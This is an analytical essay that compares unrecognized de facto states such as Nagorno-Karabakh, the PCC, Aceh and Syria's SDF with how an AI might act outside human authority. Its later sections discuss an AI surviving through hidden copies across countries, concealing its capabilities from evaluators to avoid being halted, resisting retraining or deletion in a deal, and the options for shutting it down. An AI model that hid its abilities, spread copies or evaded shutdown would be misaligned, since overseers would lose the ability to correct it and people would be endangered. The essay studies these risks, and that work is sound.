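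President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government had tried to prevent the designation. It feared that the label could lead to American military action in Brazil or to sanctions on banks that unknowingly dealt with gang members, according to Arab News' *US intends to designate two Brazilian gangs as 'terrorist organizations', Rubio says*. In September, 14 Latin American countries joined Washington in announcing sanctions on 24 criminal groups, including the PCC. Brazil did not join them, Vilanova reports in *PCC e Comando Vermelho entram na mira de coalizão liderada pelos EUA* (2026), and Diário do Nordeste's *A pedido de Trump, 14 países da América Latina anunciam sanções* (2026) adds that Brazil had not known about the measure.

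Braun (2026) writes in *Por que quase nada mudou 6 meses após classificação do PCC* that, six months after the designation, there was no public evidence that it had weakened either group's operations. It had led to no wave of major arrests or drug seizures, and Brazilian law still doesn't class the groups as terrorist. Six months is a short time for financial pressure to work, but the designation does nothing about the PCC's control of prisons, which only Brazil can change. On 3 December Brazil adopted a constitutional amendment that gives the federal government a larger role in public security, but the change is too recent to have had any effect.

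### What an AI could use instead of a prison

An AI might also influence how people behave in a market or an online community without claiming any right to rule. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems are already centers of power in their own right. It treats them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies, because they screen job applicants, decide on loans and select what people read. The argument doesn't require the systems to be conscious.

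There is a convincing case that the owners of most present AI systems hold the power. A bank, for example, chooses its lending model, sets the terms and can replace the model. But São Paulo's government owns its prisons and has not been able to stop the PCC from making rules inside them. An AI would hold power of its own only if its decisions stood even when its owner wanted to reverse them.

An AI would also need a way to enforce those decisions, and exclusion is the most likely substitute for prison. An AI that kept the reputation records for an online market could ruin a seller by giving them a low score, much as a suspension ruins a dealer's standing in the PCC. But sellers, unlike prisoners, can often move elsewhere, and the market's owner can restore their accounts. The threat would be much more serious if most markets and payment firms relied on the same records. These companies could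 limit the threat by keeping separate records and letting people appeal to a human.

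## Nagorno-Karabakh and the ways de facto states end

Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region inside Azerbaijan, governed itself for about thirty years until Azerbaijan's army defeated it in one day in September 2023. It had to hold its land, and for that it relied first on Armenia and later on Russia, but neither fought for it in 2023. The PCC claims no territory, so no army can end its rule by capturing land.

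### A victory that did not last

The Soviet authorities made Nagorno-Karabakh an autonomous province of Soviet Azerbaijan in 1923 and drew its borders to give it a large Armenian majority. In 1988 its Armenians began a campaign to join Soviet Armenia, and in September 1991 they declared independence. The war that followed drove hundreds of thousands of Armenians and Azerbaijanis from their homes. When Russia mediated a ceasefire in 1994, the Armenians held most of the province and all or part of seven districts around it (Landgraf and Seferian, *A “Frozen Conflict” Boils Over*, 2024).

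The fighting had stopped without a peace settlement, so people often called it a frozen conflict. The term is misleading because the balance of power kept changing. Azerbaijan grew rich from oil and gas and bought modern weapons, nearly 70 percent of them from Israel in the five years before 2020. Nagorno-Karabakh had no comparable income. In the early 2000s a yearly loan from Armenia covered 75 to 80 percent of its budget, according to a figure quoted in Kolstø's *The Sustainability and Future of Unrecognized Quasi-States* (2006). Caspersen and Gueudet cite a later estimate of 60 percent. Negotiators came close to a full or partial deal at least seven times, but the two sides never agreed on the region's status.

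In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked. Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, destroyed the Armenians' old Soviet air defenses. About 7,000 soldiers died in 44 days. Under a ceasefire that Russia arranged in November, Azerbaijan recovered the surrounding districts and about a third of the old province, and Armenia agreed to withdraw its troops. Nearly 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in to guard the rest of the province and its one road to Armenia, through the town of Lachin.

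Nagorno-Karabakh's leaders quickly tried to please Russia, their new protector. They made Russian an official language, and some named Russia and their own army as the guarantors of their security without mentioning Armenia.

### The blockade and the one-day war

On 12 December 2022, self-described environmental activists blocked the Lachin road. Landgraf and Seferian write that Azerbaijan's government was directing them. In April 2023 Azerbaijan set up its own checkpoint on the road. The peacekeepers and the Red Cross sometimes got food and medicine through, but an estimated 120,000 people went without regular electricity, heating and fuel. The International Court of Justice warned that the blockade could seriously harm people's health and lives. Luis Moreno-Ocampo, a former chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, told PBS that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, closed the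 road completely after this warning and therefore knew what would follow.

In early September 2023 Azerbaijani troops gathered near the front. Officials told Crisis Group that the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had raised the threat of sanctions in a call. Western diplomats said Azerbaijan had assured them that it planned no attack. Azerbaijan attacked on 19 September. The Russian peacekeepers did not resist, though they helped arrange a ceasefire. The local authorities surrendered within 24 hours, agreeing to disarm their forces and dissolve their institutions.

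Azerbaijan then opened the road, and by the morning of 28 September some 66,000 people had left, according to OSW's *The end of Nagorno-Karabakh* (2023). Within days the number passed 100,000. A drive that normally took two hours took some families 36. Armenia called this ethnic cleansing. Azerbaijan replied that people had left voluntarily and could have stayed as its citizens. After nine months of blockade and a military assault, few Armenians were likely to trust that offer, and estimates of how many stayed range from 50 to 1,000.

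Also on 28 September, the region's president decreed that the republic would cease to exist on 1 January 2024. A government in exile later annulled the decree, but it had no territory or population to govern. The republic's titles have become an embarrassment even in Armenia. In September 2026, ruling-party deputies and members of the government walked out of a parliamentary hearing on the refugees because the organizers had mentioned posts some guests once held in the republic, according to Caucasian Knot's *Pashinyan's associates left the hearings on the problems of refugees from Karabakh*. By November, about 25,000 of the displaced had bought or were buying homes in Armenia, according to MassisPost's *Some 25,000 Displaced Artsakh Armenians Have Purchased Homes or Are Building Them* (2026).

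### Why Armenia and Russia stood aside

Armenia probably could not have saved the region. In the De facto states research unit's *How Statelets Die*, Olesya Vartanyan writes that Armenia lost most of its army in 2020 and began passing responsibility for security to Russia almost immediately. In May 2023 the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, said he was ready to recognize Nagorno-Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan. This was easier to say because Armenia had never formally recognized the republic. Vartanyan adds that some of the region's leaders had publicly attacked Pashinyan and his family, although he had given them aid that earlier governments had refused.

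Russia had the means to make an attack much riskier for Azerbaijan, so its inaction needs more explanation. It was Armenia's treaty ally, but the treaty did not cover land that legally belonged to Azerbaijan. DW's *Nagorno-Karabakh* stresses the quarrel between Pashinyan and Moscow, and notes that Armenian and American troops were holding joint exercises when the attack began. Chatham House's *Russia concedes Karabakh for stake in new regional order* (2023) calls this explanation exaggerated. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and faced Western sanctions, it needed Turkey as a partner and Azerbaijan as a trade route to Iran. It did not object to the blockade in December 2022, and the following March it denied ever promising the Karabakh Armenians security.

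The dates support Chatham House's account. DW mentions Armenia's exercise with American troops and its aid to Ukraine, but both came in September 2023, nine months after Russia let the blockade begin. Blaming Pashinyan also suited Moscow. OSW (2023) describes a Russian propaganda campaign to turn Armenian anger against his government.

Russia may never have valued Nagorno-Karabakh much as a client. Vartanyan notes that Russian peacekeepers there lived in plastic cabins, whereas Russia built solid barracks almost immediately in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two Georgian regions it protects. Before 2020, some Russian officials said they did not want to lose Azerbaijan the way they had lost Georgia by recognizing those regions.

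No other outsider had much at stake. For decades Azerbaijan had blacklisted foreigners who visited Nagorno-Karabakh, and before 2020 no peacekeepers or permanent monitors were stationed there. Vartanyan also finds that people hardly mentioned the quality of the region's government after it fell, though scholars had studied it for years. She concludes that how well a de facto state governs has very little effect on how long it lasts.

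### How long de facto states last

Nagorno-Karabakh is only one case. The best evidence on many cases comes from Florea's *De Facto States: Survival and Disappearance* (2017), which follows the 34 de facto states he counted as existing between 1945 and 2011. By the end of that period, parent states had retaken six by force, six had rejoined peacefully, four, including Eritrea, had become recognized states, and 18 still existed. The median survival time was almost 29 years. Nagorno-Karabakh lasted 32 years from its declaration of independence, so it was not especially short-lived.

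Florea measured risk with hazard ratios. A hazard is the chance that an entity that has survived so far will end in the next period. Sixteen endings in 780 yearly observations is a hazard of about 2 percent a year. A hazard ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the hazard. If the presence of a patron's troops had a ratio of 0.5, it would lower an entity's yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, and its ten-year risk from about 18 percent to about 10. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. Because an entity can end in different ways, Florea estimated the risk of each kind of ending separately.

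He concluded that four factors explain much of the variation in outcomes:

- military support from outside
- state-building, meaning the courts, services and other institutions the separatists run
- divisions among the separatists
- the number of veto players in the parent state, meaning people or parties able to block a deal

Military support was associated with longer survival, as Marandici also notes, citing Florea's data. But it had no statistically significant effect on the risk that the parent state would retake the entity by force, the danger such support is meant to prevent. Patrons may send the most help to the clients in greatest danger, which would hide the benefit, so this result doesn't prove that military support is useless.

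The effects were generally small, and 16 endings are very few for this kind of analysis. Statisticians often want about ten events for each factor they test, which for four factors would mean 40 endings of each type. Florea had six by force, six by agreement and four by recognition. Recoding a single case could change a result, and four cases of recognition are too few to establish what leads to it. The findings are most useful as a check on arguments from one famous case, including Vartanyan's argument about state-building.

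### Why the two sides don't settle

Florea explains the long stalemates as a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides can still fail if one of them can't credibly promise to keep it after the balance of power shifts. Suppose the parent state offers autonomy if the separatists disarm. Once they have disarmed, nothing stops the parent state from taking the autonomy back. The separatists can foresee this, so they refuse. The parent state has a similar worry, because an autonomous government could use its budget and police to prepare another attempt at independence.

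Suppose, for illustration, that the separatists value their unrecognized independence at 5, secure autonomy at 8, and a broken promise at 0. They should accept the offer only if they think the parent state has more than a 5/8 chance of keeping its word. Few people would be that confident after a long war.

The four factors fit this account. A patron's weapons and a working government make the stalemate more valuable to the separatists, so they demand a safer promise before giving it up. Veto players make it harder for the parent state to offer anything. A divided separatist movement is easier to defeat, but a faction left out of a deal may wreck it.

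If the parent state grows stronger, the stalemate becomes less valuable to the separatists. If the risk of conquest lowers its value from 5 to 2, they should accept a promise with only a 25 percent chance of being kept, but the parent state has much less reason to make one. Nagorno-Karabakh's leaders reached this point after 2020. Vartanyan thinks they could have got better terms earlier, for example in 2015, when Russia proposed that they return some of the surrounding districts. They obstructed that plan and made serious approaches to Azerbaijan only after losing nearly everything they could have traded. She may be right about the timing, but in 2015 they had good reason to fear that Azerbaijan would take the districts and later try to take the rest.

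### Sri Lanka and Aceh

Sri Lanka ended its separatist war by force, although the Tamil Tigers were among the most capable rebel governments anywhere. They ran courts, a police force, a bank and a small navy in the north and east of the island, but they had no patron state. A ceasefire in 2002 left them in control of a large area. In 2004 their commander in the east broke away with thousands of fighters and later sided with the government. Full-scale war resumed in 2006. The army captured the Tigers' capital, Kilinochchi, in January 2009 and their last strip of coast that May, and killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran. A UN panel later found credible reports that as many as 40,000 civilians had died in the final months.

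Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, went back to Indonesia by agreement. The Free Aceh Movement had fought for independence since 1976. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed around 170,000 people there, and in August 2005 the two sides signed a peace agreement in Helsinki. Martti Ahtisaari mediated, a few months before he began work on Kosovo's status. The rebels gave up their demand for independence, and Indonesia promised self-government, local political parties and 70 percent of the revenue from Aceh's oil, gas and other resources.

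The agreement dealt with the commitment problem by dividing the exchange into stages, so neither side had to make its whole concession first and trust the other to follow. Between September and December 2005 the rebels handed over 840 weapons in four rounds, and Indonesia withdrew troops and police after each one. Monitors from the European Union and South-East Asian countries counted both. In December 2006 a former rebel won the election for governor, which gave the movement a way to defend the deal without weapons. The rebels had also been weakened by a large Indonesian offensive in 2003 and 2004, so the staged design is probably only part of the reason the agreement worked.

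### The count in 2026

Since 2011, Nagorno-Karabakh is the only one of Florea's 18 survivors whose outcome has clearly changed.

| Outcome | End of 2011 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaken by force | 6 | 7 |
| Reintegrated peacefully | 6 | 6 |
| Became a recognized state | 4 | 4 |
| Still existing | 18 | 17 |

Somaliland stays in the same row despite Israel's recognition, because one state's recognition is far from general recognition. Some long-running rebel territories in South-East Asia are hard to classify, since a movement there can accept a ceasefire or an autonomous region and keep its army. Scholars also disagree about older cases such as Republika Srpska, which Florea counts as surviving, while Caspersen and Gueudet treat it as reintegrated in 1995.

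At 2 percent a year, about five of the 18 would have ended by now. Fewer have, perhaps by luck, but perhaps because the weakest entities disappeared early and left the ones that are hardest to remove.

The table leaves out some of the most important recent endings because they happened to entities that are not among the 34. Russia, which had run the Donetsk and Luhansk republics from behind the scenes since 2014, annexed them in 2022. The table has no row for absorption by a patron.

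Kurdish-led self-rule in north-east Syria ended in August 2026. The region had never declared independence and officially wanted autonomy within Syria. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led army, had taken the area during the civil war, when it was the most important American ally against the Islamic State group (DW, 2026). The SDF controlled oil fields and border crossings, and an affiliated civilian administration governed several provinces. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the United States had a new government in Damascus to work with. In March 2025 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, to merge the two sides' institutions. They then disagreed over military command and how much autonomy the region would keep.

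The government settled the matter partly by force. The National's *Syria government and Kurdish-led SDF agree to ceasefire and integration* (2026) reports that government troops advanced in January 2026 and that the SDF lost large, resource-rich territories within two weeks. A ceasefire on 18 January gave Damascus the provinces of Raqqa and Deir al-Zour. On 30 January a fuller agreement set out how the SDF's forces and offices would join the state, with civil servants keeping their jobs. Al Majalla's *How the US got the SDF to capitulate to Damascus* describes the talks as taking place "under close US supervision". Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution* (2026) reports that on 25 August Abdi announced in Damascus that the SDF and the administration were dissolved.

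Abdi said the integration was complete, but days later a Syrian official said only that it was moving toward completion (Arab News, *Syrian official to Asharq Al-Awsat*, 2026). *How far has the Kurdish-led group's integration into Syrian state gone?* (Sheikh Ali and Lin, 2026) reports that analysts differ sharply on how much has really changed. One analyst, Suleiman Elias, thinks the large questions of oil, borders, weapons and senior posts are mostly settled. In August, the constitution still did not include Kurdish rights (Aldroubi, *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved*, 2026). The Kurds therefore gave up their army before they had the guarantee they most wanted, whereas Aceh's rebels disarmed in step with Indonesia's withdrawal.

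Florea's categories do not fit this case well either. Abdi signed an agreement, but he had already lost a short war and his patron's support. The SDF avoided the mass flight seen in Nagorno-Karabakh, partly because Washington still wanted an orderly result and Damascus was willing to take in SDF fighters and officials.

### What Kolstø expected in 2006

The Norwegian scholar Kolstø attributed the survival of unrecognized states to five things: a shared national identity, a large army for their size, a weak parent state, a patron, and half-hearted international involvement. He added that peacekeepers usually helped the breakaway side by acting as extra border guards. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the Russian peacekeepers stopped doing this when Azerbaijan challenged them.

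He expected most of these entities to end up back in their parent states. He thought the most likely outcome was a negotiated federal arrangement, followed by outright reabsorption, then independence, and finally union with the patron. Seven of the clear cases on his list still existed when he wrote: Transnistria, Abkhazia, South Ossetia, Nagorno-Karabakh, Northern Cyprus, Somaliland and Tamil Eelam, the Tamil Tigers' would-be state. Twenty years later, parent states have retaken two of them by force, and the other five still exist. None has rejoined its parent state in a federation. Turkish Cypriots voted for a federal settlement in 2004, but Greek Cypriots rejected it.

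Kolstø gave no deadline, so he could still be right about the de facto states that survive. But he seems to have overestimated the chances of compromise, although his own article explains why leaders resist it. They would have to give up the presidency of an unrecognized country for a lesser job in another country. He knew that outsiders would have to push them to compromise, but outsiders rarely pushed hard enough.

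Kolstø was more accurate about force. Croatia retook its Serb-held region in 1995 after quietly building a strong army, and Western governments said little about the flight of the Serb population. He warned that this could encourage other parent states to try the same once they felt strong enough. Azerbaijan's campaign closely matched that description.

### How an AI's independence might end

Several of these endings have parallels for an AI acting outside human authority. An AI with a single host would be more vulnerable than Nagorno-Karabakh was, because Armenia and Russia could only decline to defend it, while a host can switch the AI off. Cutting the AI's electricity, computing power or payments would resemble the Lachin blockade. Unlike the blockade, this would not leave civilians starving, so people would have less reason to hesitate, though customers who relied on the AI's services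 could suffer.

A deal would face the commitment problem on both sides. An AI that surrendered its copies and its money would have no protection against people then retraining or deleting it. People could not be sure that it had surrendered everything. Aceh's monitors could count 840 weapons, but a hidden copy of an AI is much harder to find. Exchanging concessions in stages would help only if inspectors could verify each stage.

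People might also tolerate a stalemate if removing the AI seemed worse than leaving it alone. Azerbaijan took about 25 years to become strong enough to reverse its defeat, but AI systems can improve a great deal within months. People who expected to be weaker next year would have a strong reason to act now, as would an AI that expected people to develop better ways of stopping it.

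## What the cases share, and where an AI differs

Nagorno-Karabakh fell because the two states that had protected it would not fight for it. Most of the other authorities also relied on somebody else's army, market or offices for part of what recognition gives a state. The table lists what each one relied on, who could take it away, and what happened when they did.

| Authority | What stood in for recognition | Who could withdraw it | What happened |
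|---|---|---|---|
| Transnistria | Russian gas and troops | Russia | Free gas ended in 2025; output fell by nearly 18 percent, but the government survived |
| Abkhazia | Russian money and border guards | Russia | Payments stopped in 2024; the president fell, but parliament still rejected Moscow's terms |
| Northern Cyprus | Turkish troops and subsidies | Turkey | Turkey has kept them in place |
| Manchukuo | Japan's army | Japan | It ended when the Soviet army overran Manchuria in 1945 |
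| Donetsk | Russian weapons and command | Russia | Russia annexed it in 2022 |
| Somaliland | Port duties, emigrants' money, a weak parent state | No single outsider | Saudi livestock bans cut its revenue, but it survived |
| Rhodesia | Neighbors' ports and railways | Mozambique, South Africa | Its leader accepted majority rule in 1976 |
| North Korea | Chinese trade and banks, Russian orders | China, Russia | Both still tolerate evasion |
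| Taiwan | American arms and law, unofficial offices | The United States; each host government | Papua New Guinea closed one office in 2026; American support continues |
| Kosovo before 2008 | UN administration, NATO troops | Western governments | They recognized it instead |
| Taliban since 2021 | Control of Afghanistan | Nobody, short of an invasion | Most American aid ended in 2025; they did not give way |
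| Hezbollah | Cabinet seats, Lebanese allies, Iranian weapons | Its allies, Iran | It lost its veto in 2025 but kept many weapons |
| PCC | Prisons that the state runs | The Brazilian state | It still governs most prisoners in São Paulo |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Armenian troops, then Russian peacekeepers | Armenia, Russia | It surrendered within 24 hours in 2023 |

North Korea already has recognition, so in its case Chinese traders and banks make up for the legal trade that sanctions forbid.

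### What the cases have in common

All these authorities depended on someone with recognition, even those that looked self-sufficient. Somaliland's customs revenue came from a port whose main export went to Saudi Arabia. Before 2021 the Taliban supervised schools that foreign donors paid for and taxed trucks carrying supplies to NATO. The PCC governs prisoners whom the Brazilian state feeds and houses. Bougainville during its isolation comes closest to an exception.

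The choice of cases partly explains this pattern. An authority that nobody helped would probably collapse early, and Florea's definition leaves out any that lasted less than two years. Recognized states also depend on others for fuel, loans and weapons. Whether an authority could replace those it depended on mattered more than the dependence itself. Rhodesia, for example, could replace its oil companies but not South Africa's railways.

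The supplier's interests also limited what an authority could do. Turkish Cypriots cannot reach a settlement with the south without Turkey, and Taiwan gave up its research reactor when Washington insisted. Abkhaz protesters resisted more than most in 2024, when they blocked a demand that Moscow cared about.

Governments often left an authority alone because removing it would have harmed them more than tolerating it. That is why Moldova still lets gas through to Transnistria, Britain never confronted South Africa over Rhodesia's oil, and the Lebanese army has not tried to disarm Hezbollah by force.

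This kind of protection was unreliable because it depended on other people's calculations. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it needed Azerbaijan more, though Nagorno-Karabakh had no part in that war. Hezbollah had more influence over these calculations than most because its weapons made it hard to remove, but each war it entered also made it harder to tolerate.

### How long an AI would need people

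An AI would start out just as dependent, because people make its chips, generate its electricity and repair its machines. Whether that dependence would last is the subject of a model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. The model divides a stock of resources between people and an AI, and asks when people end up at least as well off as they were before AI existed. An AI that cares nothing for people will still give them resources if it needs their help or if they could damage it. Leaving aside a technical threshold, people can get enough only if

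share people need < output the AI would lose without their help + output they could destroy

where both terms on the right are fractions of what the AI could produce at full strength.

Suppose people need 30 percent of the resources. An AI that could produce only 60 percent of its full output without them would give up as much as 40 percent to keep their help, so a deal is possible. If it learned to produce 75 percent alone, it would offer at most 25 percent, which is too little. If people could also destroy another 10 percent, the AI would offer up to 35 percent, and a deal would be possible again. But the AI would then be giving up resources to avoid harm, and it would be better off if people did not exist.

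Growth alone does not end an AI's dependence on people, because the condition compares fractions. But growth does weaken threats, because damage that destroys a tenth of an AI's output today would destroy only a hundredth if its output grew tenfold.

Mohseni also finds that only suppliers the AI cannot replace have leverage over it. If several groups offer the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Rhodesia's oil suppliers competed in much this way. But a company or state that controlled the supply of chips could keep strong leverage over an AI while everyone else had none. Other people's welfare would then depend on how that company or state treated them.

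The model assumes that an AI's independence grows with its abilities, which may be wrong if people keep finding new work that AI needs them to do. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists what an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. Some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. Skill at writing software does not remove any of these needs, so an AI could do most office work and still be far from independent.

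### What an AI would lack

Transnistria's residents help to protect their government by being there, because an attack would endanger them, although the danger to residents did not stop Azerbaijan from attacking Nagorno-Karabakh. An AI has no citizens, but an attack on it could well hurt people who depend on the same equipment. Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of power and industry would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. The danger to them would help to protect the AI, as it does Transnistria's government, whether or not they wanted the AI to survive.

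Loyalty is harder to replace. White Rhodesian voters stood by their government through a decade of sanctions, and Taliban commanders fought for twenty years. Copies of an AI might cooperate more closely than any army because they would start with the same goals. But their goals could diverge once different hosts retrained them, and Florea's work suggests that such divisions matter.

An AI also has no land. Every data center stands on some state's territory, and that state's police can enter it without crossing a border. Somaliland lost its main livestock market for years but still held its capital, Hargeisa, while an AI that lost its last host would have nowhere to retreat to. A state does not always control what happens on its territory. The PCC makes rules inside state-owned prisons, and Hezbollah dug tunnels in a country whose government wanted it disarmed. But both had people on site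 who could resist, whereas the people in an ordinary data center work for its owner.

No parent state has a settled claim to an AI that has escaped its owner. This might help the AI, because many governments avoid dealing with Abkhazia and Northern Cyprus out of respect for Georgia and Cyprus, and an AI's former owner would have much less diplomatic weight. If the AI ran in several countries, each government might also wait for another to act. But no parent state could make recognition easier by consenting to the AI's independence, as Sudan did for South Sudan.

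An AI's legal arguments would be weak too, because it has neither the colonial border that Somaliland appeals to nor a people's right to self-determination, which Western Sahara's independence movement claims. The UN Charter's ban on force would not help it, because a government that seizes a data center on its own territory is enforcing its own laws. Legal arguments seldom stopped an army by themselves, and the International Court of Justice could not get the Lachin road reopened. But such arguments did give sympathetic governments a respectable reason to help, and a government that wanted to shelter an AI would have to find a different reason.

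### What might help it

A territorial authority can lose everything in one place, as the Tamil Tigers did when their war ended on a strip of beach. An AI with copies in several countries could lose most of them and keep operating. If nobody knew where the remaining copies were, governments might have to disrupt equipment indiscriminately. Gruetzemacher thinks such disruption is likely in a serious incident, and it is the main reason to expect so much harm to bystanders.

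An AI might also hide, which a government with border posts and tax offices cannot do. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are not too common and lose little enough by hiding, all of them will conceal their abilities, including the benevolent ones. The loss must be smaller than the value of being allowed to continue multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators catch 60 percent of concealment, it will hide whenever it would lose less than 40 by doing so. On this reasoning, concealment alone would not prove that an AI was hostile.

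Hiding also limits what an organization can do. The PCC's members can stay anonymous partly because their organization needs no embassies or seaport. An AI that bought large numbers of chips, hired people or threatened a government would draw attention, but people might notice too late or disagree about what they had noticed. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response to such an incident.

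An AI's speed would make diplomatic delay more dangerous. Azerbaijan's blockade gave diplomats nine months to react, and they still failed to prevent the attack. An AI could make many moves while a cabinet was arranging to meet. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) worries that even leaders whose governments use AI could become onlookers to a contest at machine speed. The paper's evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a handful of informal experiments with three chatbots. Speed is of limited use for physical projects, since an AI might design a chip factory in a day but somebody would still have to build it.

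Finally, an AI needs little to survive compared with a population. A program can stop for months and start again unharmed, so a siege would not wear an AI down as it wore down Nagorno-Karabakh. But a siege would leave the AI unable to do much, because it cannot govern while dormant and needs many chips to do many things at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, points out that a rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power among scattered devices while its opponents had whole data centers to use against it.

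### Fighting an AI that has already spread

Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organization RAND, assumes the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. The paper examines three options the United States could carry out alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. The damage would still be hard to predict. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities are well shielded. The pulse would probably do more harm to power lines, which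 people also depend on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but might not be possible. The internet has no central switch, and the companies that carry its traffic are spread across many countries. A capable AI might find routes that remained open, while banks, emergency services and the people trying to organize a response would lose their connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and somebody would still have to remove it.

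People could also use software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread rapidly and use up the computing power the AI needed, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. Both are speculative. Tight human control might cause the hunter to lose to an opponent without such limits, but without that control the hunter could become a second problem. This difficulty is familiar to patrons, who want a client that is strong enough to fight but will stop when told to.

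Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, although the software looks somewhat more promising than the others. Governments should therefore plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. These findings apply only to an AI that has already spread. The paper excludes more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

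The local measures matter because they do much less harm. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by severity. The mildest disrupt at most a single data center. More serious ones shut down groups of data centers, parts of the network or fleets of robots. The most severe shut off power and factories, which is so harmful that it makes sense only if the AI threatens something worse. Governments would probably hesitate at each step, as they did with Transnistria and Rhodesia, and that hesitation would give more time to an AI that only the most severe measures could stop.

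Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful in advance, for example by protecting supplies of food and medicine and building backup power. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI that expected them to do so would have less reason to challenge them. Moldova's experience with Transnistria shows that this can work between human opponents. Moldova depended on Transnistria's cheap electricity for decades, and it could apply more pressure once it had other suppliers.

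### When nobody knows who attacked

All of this assumes that governments know they are dealing with an AI, which they might not. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four "Robot Insurgency" games that RAND ran over two months from the spring of 2025. Across the games, fifty players, including current and former American officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

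In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

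Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolate data centers that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second half they also wanted to strike back at the AI, but were unsure how. It did not communicate, so they had to guess at its goals. In all four games they wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up before such an emergency.

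Games like these record what informed people would want to do, but they cannot show what would work. RAND's designers also made bargaining impossible by choosing an AI that had already spread and never communicated. But the difficulty of identifying the attacker is realistic. A government could hide behind an AI, as Russia hid behind the Donetsk People's Republic, or claim that an AI under its direction had gone rogue. An AI that really was acting alone might gain time while governments suspected each other.

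### Why a deal with an AI might fail

If people and an AI could reach a deal, nobody would need to use force. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the proposal for AI rights, gives several reasons to doubt that they could. He is writing about AI systems that have roughly human levels of power and goals that conflict with people's. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain.

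He starts from the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most disputes end without fighting. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40 percent is better for both than war.

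The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 56 percent from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with an AI. Scores on tests of AI ability are a poor guide to the outcome of a war, and there has been no war between people and AI to learn from. People may also assume that machines will always obey, and both sides would have reason to bluff.

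Two sides that agree about their chances of winning may still not trust each other to keep a deal. Florea saw this commitment problem behind the long stalemates of de facto states. Goldstein points out that with an AI, the thing being negotiated may itself change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and one that people allowed to improve itself a little would be stronger. A compromise between the two would still shift power one way or the other.

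If fighting did start, it might be hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often stop at places both can recognize without discussing them, such as a river or a coastline, and he called these focal points. Goldstein uses a simple game to show why they matter. Each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

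Shared markers help create that expectation, and an AI may have few of them. Two states can each avoid attacking the other's cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own. Its data centers may also be inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill civilians on the human side.

De facto states are much easier for their rivals to understand than an AI would be. The Green Line has marked the limit of each side's control in Cyprus for half a century. Officials from Chișinău and Tiraspol have dealt with each other since the 1990s, and each side knows what the other buys, fears and is likely to refuse. Such familiarity does not always keep the peace, since Armenians and Azerbaijanis had lived beside each other for generations before they went to war. Still, it would be worse to face an opponent with no border and no history. People could run a copy of the AI and watch how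 it behaved, an advantage that no rival of a de facto state has had. Current models often suspect that they are being watched, which makes these observations less useful.

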